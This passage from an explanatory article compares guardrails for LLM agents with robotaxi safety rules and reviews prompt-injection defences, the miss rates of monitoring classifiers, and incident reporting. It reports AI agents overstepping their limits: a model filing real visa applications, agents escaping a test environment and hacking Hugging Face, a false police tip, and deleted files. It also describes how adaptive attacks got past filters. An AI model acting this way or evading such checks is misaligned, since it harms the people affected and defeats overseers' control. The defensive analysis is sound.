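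The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval.

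GPT-4o is now an old model, and fewer attacks succeed against newer models even without a guardrail, so a guardrail has fewer to prevent. Against Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it.

Progent enforces its policy exactly, but the policy's quality depends on the LLM or person who wrote it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism and warns that planted text may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it doesn't catch false statements in the agent's answers to the user.

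### CaMeL: keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL is designed so that planted text can't add new steps to the agent's plan. It splits the work between two LLMs (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data, and writes a short program for the whole job. A second LLM reads the data and has no access to the tools.

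For the database, the program might list the tables, look up when each was last used, and delete those unused since 2024. If an attacker has left a note in the database with an instruction to email the customer table to an outside address, the table won't be emailed, because the program has no step that sends email. A note could still affect a decision already in the program. If it leads the second LLM to report that the customer table has been unused since 2019, the program will delete the table. CaMeL can also apply exact policies about where data came from and where it may go, but the tests below didn't use any.

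The researchers tested a harder arrangement, in which one agent hands parts of a task to others. They ran 949 attack cases on each model:

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With data also kept separate between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
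| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In each of the few attacks that got past CaMeL, one agent copied text from a website or database into its message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The agents were secure individually but not when combined. The version in the last column sends such text through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read.

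On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures happened because CaMeL commits to a program before seeing any data. If the usage log is empty, an ordinary agent can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner included that fallback in the program.

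For GPT-5.5, the guardrail reduced useful work with no measured benefit, because none of the attacks had worked without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these were fixed attacks and that stronger ones have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. One of them helped design the original CaMeL, so this isn't a fully independent test.

### Turning written policies into checks

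Many organisations already have staff handbooks and safety manuals. Several systems use an LLM to translate these documents into rules a computer can check.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract logical rules from policy documents. For example, "staff must not delete customer records without the owner's consent" becomes a rule with two predicates: whether the action deletes customer records, and whether the owner has consented. When an agent proposes an action, models and other tools judge whether each predicate is true. The rules have learned weights because GPT-4o may have extracted some of them incorrectly. ShieldAgent estimates how well the situation fits the weighted rules with and without the action, and allows the action unless it worsens the fit by more than a set margin. An action can therefore go ahead even if it breaks a rule with a low weight.

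On its designers' own benchmark, ShieldAgent judged about 91 per cent of cases correctly, raised false alarms on 4.8 per cent of the safe ones, and took about half a minute per case. It did less well in a live test on six sites, where it raised the average share of a web agent's completed tasks that complied with policy from 45 to 64 per cent. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, compliance rose from 23 to 51 per cent, so about half of the completed tasks still broke a rule. These results are from 2025 and used models that are now old.

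Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to turn laboratory safety rules for a simulated robot into a form with fixed fields. For example, the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite", in the entry for hydrochloric acid, becomes a pair of chemicals, the actions "pour", "transfer" and "mix", a condition on what the container already holds, and the response "block". Code then checks each of the robot's movements against the form. The language model only translates the rules in advance, and a separate learned policy controls the robot.

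LabGuard's headline result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent. The higher figure comes from checks that an untrained version of the translator produced, so it doesn't show how an unguarded robot would have performed. In a more informative test, a replay of 70 hazardous scenarios, the translated rules caught 41 (59 per cent) and raised 7 false alarms. Rules that people had filled in by hand caught 54. LabGuard had no suitable type of check for the other 16, such as a reaction that produces too much heat, so even a perfect translation would have missed them.

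Other work from 2026, on office and customer-service agents, mostly favours exact checks. *NOMOS* (2026) compared rules compiled from a written policy with an LLM that judged every proposed change. Over 250 simulated conversations, the LLM judge needed 347 extra model calls, while the compiled rules needed none and took a few millionths of a second per decision. The agent's success rate didn't differ significantly between the two. *PolicyGuide* (2026), tested with GPT-5.4, still uses an LLM judge so that it can follow a whole conversation instead of one action. In *ActGov* (2026), exact rules make the decision, but an LLM supplies some of the facts, such as where a parameter came from, and can get them wrong.

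*LEANGUARD* (2026) goes furthest in verifying its checker, using Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the checker makes the decisions its policy calls for. In customer-service tests with five Qwen models, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy prohibited, and the guarded agents made none. That result was guaranteed, because the checker blocked calls using the same policy that defined the violations. Guarding the agents didn't significantly change task success when they received an explanation of each refusal, but four of the five models completed fewer tasks when they received only the refusal.

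### Tests by outsiders

Testing with fixed attacks can make a guardrail look better than it is, because real attackers change their wording when an attack fails. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that rewrites its planted text after seeing whether earlier attempts worked. They didn't design Progent or CaMeL, though some of them designed a rival defence. On GPT-4o mini, a learned filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28 per cent of the rewritten ones. Progent let through 7.7 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent for an agent with no defence.

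CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced useful work the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that limiting what an agent can do works better than trying to recognise suspicious text.

Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini also succeeded more often when the user let outside content determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. They succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on these requests, and at most 64 per cent of the time when the user named the action. "Tidy the database" is closer to the first kind of request than "delete orders_2019" is.

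Nguyen and colleagues tested agents that had a single tool for running any command. On their especially vulnerable tasks, about 44 per cent of attacks still succeeded against two learned filters, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard. Warnings in the prompt protected the agents much better. Exact rules are probably also harder to write for this kind of agent, because they have to distinguish between commands by what each would do. An office agent has separate tools for reading and sending email, so a rule can allow one and prohibit the other. The researchers also repeated successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents with more structured tools, and only 22 per cent of the 456 repeats worked. The tools may not explain the whole difference, since the agents differ in other ways and some attacks would probably have failed on a second try even against the original agents.

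The table summarises the five main designs. "Useful work lost" includes false alarms where the researchers didn't measure completed tasks.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Predicate | What researchers tested | Harmful actions | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | People, or o1 | Exact | Coding agent, robot, Apollo | 79% of risky programs flagged; all robot and driving hazards stopped | Robot's safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
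| Progent | An LLM, for each task | Exact | GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little in that test; up to 7 points in AutoDojo |
| CaMeL | An LLM writes the plan; people can add policies | Exact, though an LLM reads the data | Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | Successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 points on average |
| ShieldAgent | GPT-4o, from policy documents | Judged by models | Web agent | Live policy compliance rose from 45% to 64% | False alarms on 4.8% of safe cases |
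| LabGuard | Qwen3-8B, from laboratory rules | Exact, in simulation | Simulated laboratory robot | 41 of 70 hazards caught | 7 false alarms in the replay |

### What nobody has measured

The AgentSpec, ShieldAgent and LabGuard figures all come from the systems' own designers, who chose the benchmarks and, in AgentSpec's case, also decided which flagged programs were harmless. Another team might write worse rules or use them on an agent the designers never considered.

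Most of the benchmarks also involve an attacker or a user who asks for something dangerous. The developer who lost 48,000 files had asked for something harmless, and nobody had planted any instructions. CaMeL's separation of instructions from data doesn't prevent a planner's mistakes about the folders. The customer-service tests come closer to this case, because an agent can break a policy while trying to help an ordinary customer, but they are simulated and nobody loses any data.

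No developer in these studies has published long-term counts of tool calls, blocked actions and harmful incidents for agents with guardrails. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such damage, so it has an interest in finding many cases. Calculating an incident rate would also require the number of jobs that agents completed safely, just as calculating a robotaxi crash rate requires mileage.

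A company whose agents do 10,000 jobs a day could collect this evidence in a month. By the rule of three, about 300,000 jobs without a destructive mistake would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such mistakes happen in fewer than one job in 100,000.

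## Which lessons from cars carry over to LLM agents?

A lesson from robotaxis applies to LLM agents only where the agents' guardrails work much as the cars' rules do. Accident rates don't carry over at all, but the ways in which rule layers fail carry over fairly well. The fallbacks carry over less well than the failures, because a guardrail can often test an action beforehand or undo it, which a car can't do.

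### Which conditions can code check exactly?

A speed limit is one of the most exact rules in driving, but a car still has to measure its own speed to obey it, and to keep a safe following distance it also has to measure another vehicle's speed. A rule about files needs no measurement, because the guardrail only compares two locations. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products, lists a rule that Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and to folders inside that one.

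Network rules can be equally exact. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of approved addresses where possible (*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026). Such a list works like a map that keeps robotaxis off freeways. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes an incident that such a list might have prevented. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. If the network had allowed connections only to the practice copy, the model couldn't have reached the real form, however it understood its task.

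Other rules depend on what a text means or what a person wanted:

| Rule for the agent | What the guardrail has to check | How exact is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write only inside the project folder | Where the file really is | Exact, once the software has followed any links |
| Spend at most $200 a day | The running total | Exact, if every payment goes through the check |
| Connect only to approved sites | The address | Exact about the destination, but not about what the agent sends there |
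| Don't leak secrets by email | What the text reveals, and to whom | Exact for known password formats; otherwise a judgement |
| Don't go beyond what the user asked | What the user meant | A judgement |

Developers can sometimes replace part of a judgement with a factual check. Sending code to an online repository may be routine or a serious leak, depending on who can read the repository. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its checker now looks up whether the repository is public or private before the agent sends the code.

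The last row of the table is harder to improve. In auto mode, Claude Code sends risky-looking actions to a classifier, an LLM that decides whether to allow each one. In a test reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

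Two reasonable people could read the same request to an LLM agent and disagree about what the user had permitted. Few rules for cars depend on this kind of judgment. A school bus's stop arm is either out or folded, so if a car's software is unsure which, better perception would settle the question.

Agents have one large advantage over cars, in that a guardrail can try an action before committing to it. This matters because the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which tells a computer to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, with different clean-up instructions, it deletes the source code.

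Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in a sealed-off environment and gives an LLM a short report of what changed. If the LLM rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Without an approval step, 71.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

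| What the LLM approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Only the middle row applies to a car's checker, because it can only predict what will happen if the car follows a plan. With predictions, the approver here caught harm at least as well as it did with observed effects, but it still blocked most of the harmless commands. With observed effects, it missed less harm and blocked fewer harmless commands than with the text alone, just as better perception reduces both kinds of error for a car.

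The designers built this benchmark themselves, and it contains no tool that behaves well during the rehearsal and badly later. Caper also can't rehearse sending an email to a customer, because its sealed environment has no network access. Its method therefore suits coding agents much better than agents that mostly send messages or make payments.

### When is it safe to stop an agent?

A guardrail that blocks an action before it starts leaves everything as it was. This is usually a better fallback than braking, because a car that brakes can be hit from behind. When the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Anthropic points out that a false alarm therefore leads to only one retry in most cases. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over, or the software ends the run if the agent is unattended.

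Stopping an agent halfway through a job is riskier than stopping it before it starts. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's website to a new database. It takes the old database offline, copies the records and then switches the new one on. If a rule blocks the copying because the records contain personal data, the shop has no working website. Stopping would have been harmless before the old database went offline, but after that the safe choices are to finish the job or reverse it.

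This is the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in the Simplex architecture. A guardrail that checks one command at a time may allow a command that takes a database offline. The guardrail would have to check the whole sequence before the first step, or the developer could make the job all-or-nothing, so that an interruption automatically restores the old database. Ending an unattended run at a bad moment causes the same problem.

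An agent may fail to undo the damage it causes. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which lets each command run and then shows the agent a summary of the changes so that it can reverse them. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. This is a poor check because the agent that chose the command also judges its results.

Some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, can't be undone. They seem to be rare: Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates from about a million tool calls that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls without seeing the customers' whole systems. Even at that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would take about four irreversible actions. Those few actions would be a sensible place for the strictest rules, or for a person's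 approval.

### Can a new model upset an unchanged rule?

In Waymo's school-bus recall, a new way of predicting other road users' intentions changed the outcome of an older feature. An exact rule for an agent is better protected from changes to the model, because a check on file locations gives the same answer whichever model proposes the file. But the number and kind of dangerous proposals can change. Wu and colleagues ran two models on the same 682 coding tasks with no approval step, and 19.7 per cent of tasks ended in harm with one model and 52.7 per cent with the other. If a guardrail prevented nine tenths of the harm, about 2 per cent of tasks would still end in harm with the first model and 5 per cent with the second. Neither model is an update of the other, so the gap between successive versions may be smaller.

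A guardrail that relies on an LLM can also get worse when its own model changes. When Caper used a weaker model as its approver, harm on the 102 dangerous tasks rose from 7.8 to 33.3 per cent, even though the approver still received the same kind of report on each command's effects.

An update that improves a classifier overall can still make it miss attacks it used to catch. Anthropic strengthened its classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past it. Anthropic reports that, on a separate set of attacks it hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. The update was clearly worth making, but the new misses show why developers should rerun old tests after every update, including those the previous version passed.

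Some incompatibilities are obvious and fairly harmless. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under fixed policies, found that requests to Claude Opus 5 failed under an older version of Claude Code before the agent received any usable reply, so the agent couldn't delete anything. The school-bus problem was more dangerous because the cars kept driving normally almost everywhere else.

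An update can also replace the guardrail itself. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. Auto mode ignores user-written rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a rule can stop applying even though the user's settings file hasn't changed.

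None of these tests compares the same rules before and after a model update. Agents could plausibly fail silently, as in the school-bus case, especially where a rule's priority depends on a model's estimate, but the evidence is still indirect.

### Approval prompts and remote assistants

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions when the car's software is uncertain about a situation. But without auto mode, Claude Code routinely prompts its user to approve commands and file changes, which can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97 per cent.

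A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97 per cent of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more often they have to approve something.

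The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16, so some commands were apparently hard for both. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers were working on an unfamiliar project with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. Its data from real use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval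 may have been doing riskier work.

The classifier's error rates depend heavily on the test. Its 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate for such actions could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic also accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The classifier's first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Adding a second, more careful stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent and raised misses to 17 per cent.

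Outside researchers found a much larger gap when the danger was hidden. Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with another company's agent and report that 62.7 per cent of the 102 tasks with a harmful tool ended in harm. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' effects, so it had little information for detecting the harm.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are shown, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that users read the plans. For an LLM agent, asking users to approve the plan and then enforcing its limits in code looks more promising than asking them to approve every command. But the remote agent's mistake in Austin shows that people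 can give a wrong answer even to an occasional, specific question.

Experienced users also supervise differently. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, users go from interrupting 5 per cent of turns to interrupting around 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, much like a safety driver in a test car. Stepping in can work for a slow mistake in a long job, but a person can't react in time when an agent deletes hundreds of files a second.

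### What do companies have to report?

Robotaxi companies must report crashes and file recalls, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Reporting for AI agents is newer and covers much less. The United States had no broad legal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hadn't yet caused concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September. State and European rules fill part of the gap, as Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe. These were the main arrangements at the end of November 2026:

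| Source of the rule | What developers should report | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law |
| New York and Illinois | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Laws that take effect at the start of 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Law, though the definition is disputed |
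| White House task force | Security incidents involving their models | Immediately | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalties |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incidents and near-misses | Depends on the incident | Voluntary |

The thresholds for reporting AI incidents are high. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout has clearly met the American states' definition of a reportable incident. Smaller failures, such as an agent deleting a professor's lecture notes, fall even further below the threshold.

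The White House acted in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the White House task force called disclosure a national security obligation but didn't specify how it would enforce that obligation. The more detailed federal guidance that followed defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

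Near-miss reports could capture cases in which a rule worked, which car crash data leaves out. If companies recorded every dangerous action that a guardrail blocked, others could learn which rules were useful. But Hoefer notes that candid reports can also help somebody sue the company. GovAI therefore recommends trying out legal protection for early reporting, together with independent investigations of serious cases and follow-up to make sure companies fix the cause. That follow-up would resemble NHTSA's inquiries into whether a recall worked.

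Companies also have to notice an incident before they can report it. A harmful message from an agent may be harder to notice than a robotaxi crash, because it can look like any other message. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

It is also less clear who should report incidents involving LLM agents. Waymo develops its driving software and runs the service, but with an LLM agent, one company may train the model, another may build the agent around it, and a third may deploy it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

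None of these rules, as described, requires companies to publish how many tasks their agents complete, the equivalent of a robotaxi's mileage. Developers could supply that number fairly easily because their software already handles every tool call. For human drivers, researchers have to estimate the distance traveled.

### Are cars a useful guide or a misleading one?

*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by an automation expert who had recently worked at the US highway safety agency, draws five conclusions about AI from self-driving vehicles. The best argument for the comparison is that agents have already failed in several of the same ways as the cars. Checkers miss dangers that their inputs don't show, two checks fail on the same cases, people approve the wrong thing, and improved versions lose some of the old ones' abilities. In both cars and agents,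 these problems come from putting a check around a component that nobody can fully inspect.

The best argument against the comparison is that cars do one well-defined job. Language models have no equivalent of the Texas traffic code, as Urmson noted, and many agents have no operational design domain (ODD) either. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that half of downloaded agents are designed to operate in unconstrained environments. Users can also weaken an agent's rules, which a robotaxi passenger can't do. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An agent can also receive hostile instructions or look for another route to a goal that a rule has blocked, whereas a driving planner doesn't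 try to get around its checker.

The comparison is most misleading when people use the safety record of cars to justify confidence in LLM agents. Hightower (2026), a commentator on AI software, for example, likens developers who trust their own approvals to drivers who wrongly believe they are safer than "full self-driving mode". The strongest safety figures for cars come from hundreds of millions of miles driven in real traffic by Waymo's driverless fleet, whereas the figures for auto mode come mostly from planted commands, simulated attacks and a selected group of sessions.

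The comparison with cars holds better for some agents than for others. A company might run an agent that only issues refunds, with four tools, a spending cap and a log of every action. That agent has something close to an operational design domain (ODD), its main rules are exact, and the company can count its mistakes per thousand refunds. A general assistant with access to somebody's email, files and bank account has none of these advantages, so the record of a robotaxi that stays on mapped streets is much weaker evidence about it.
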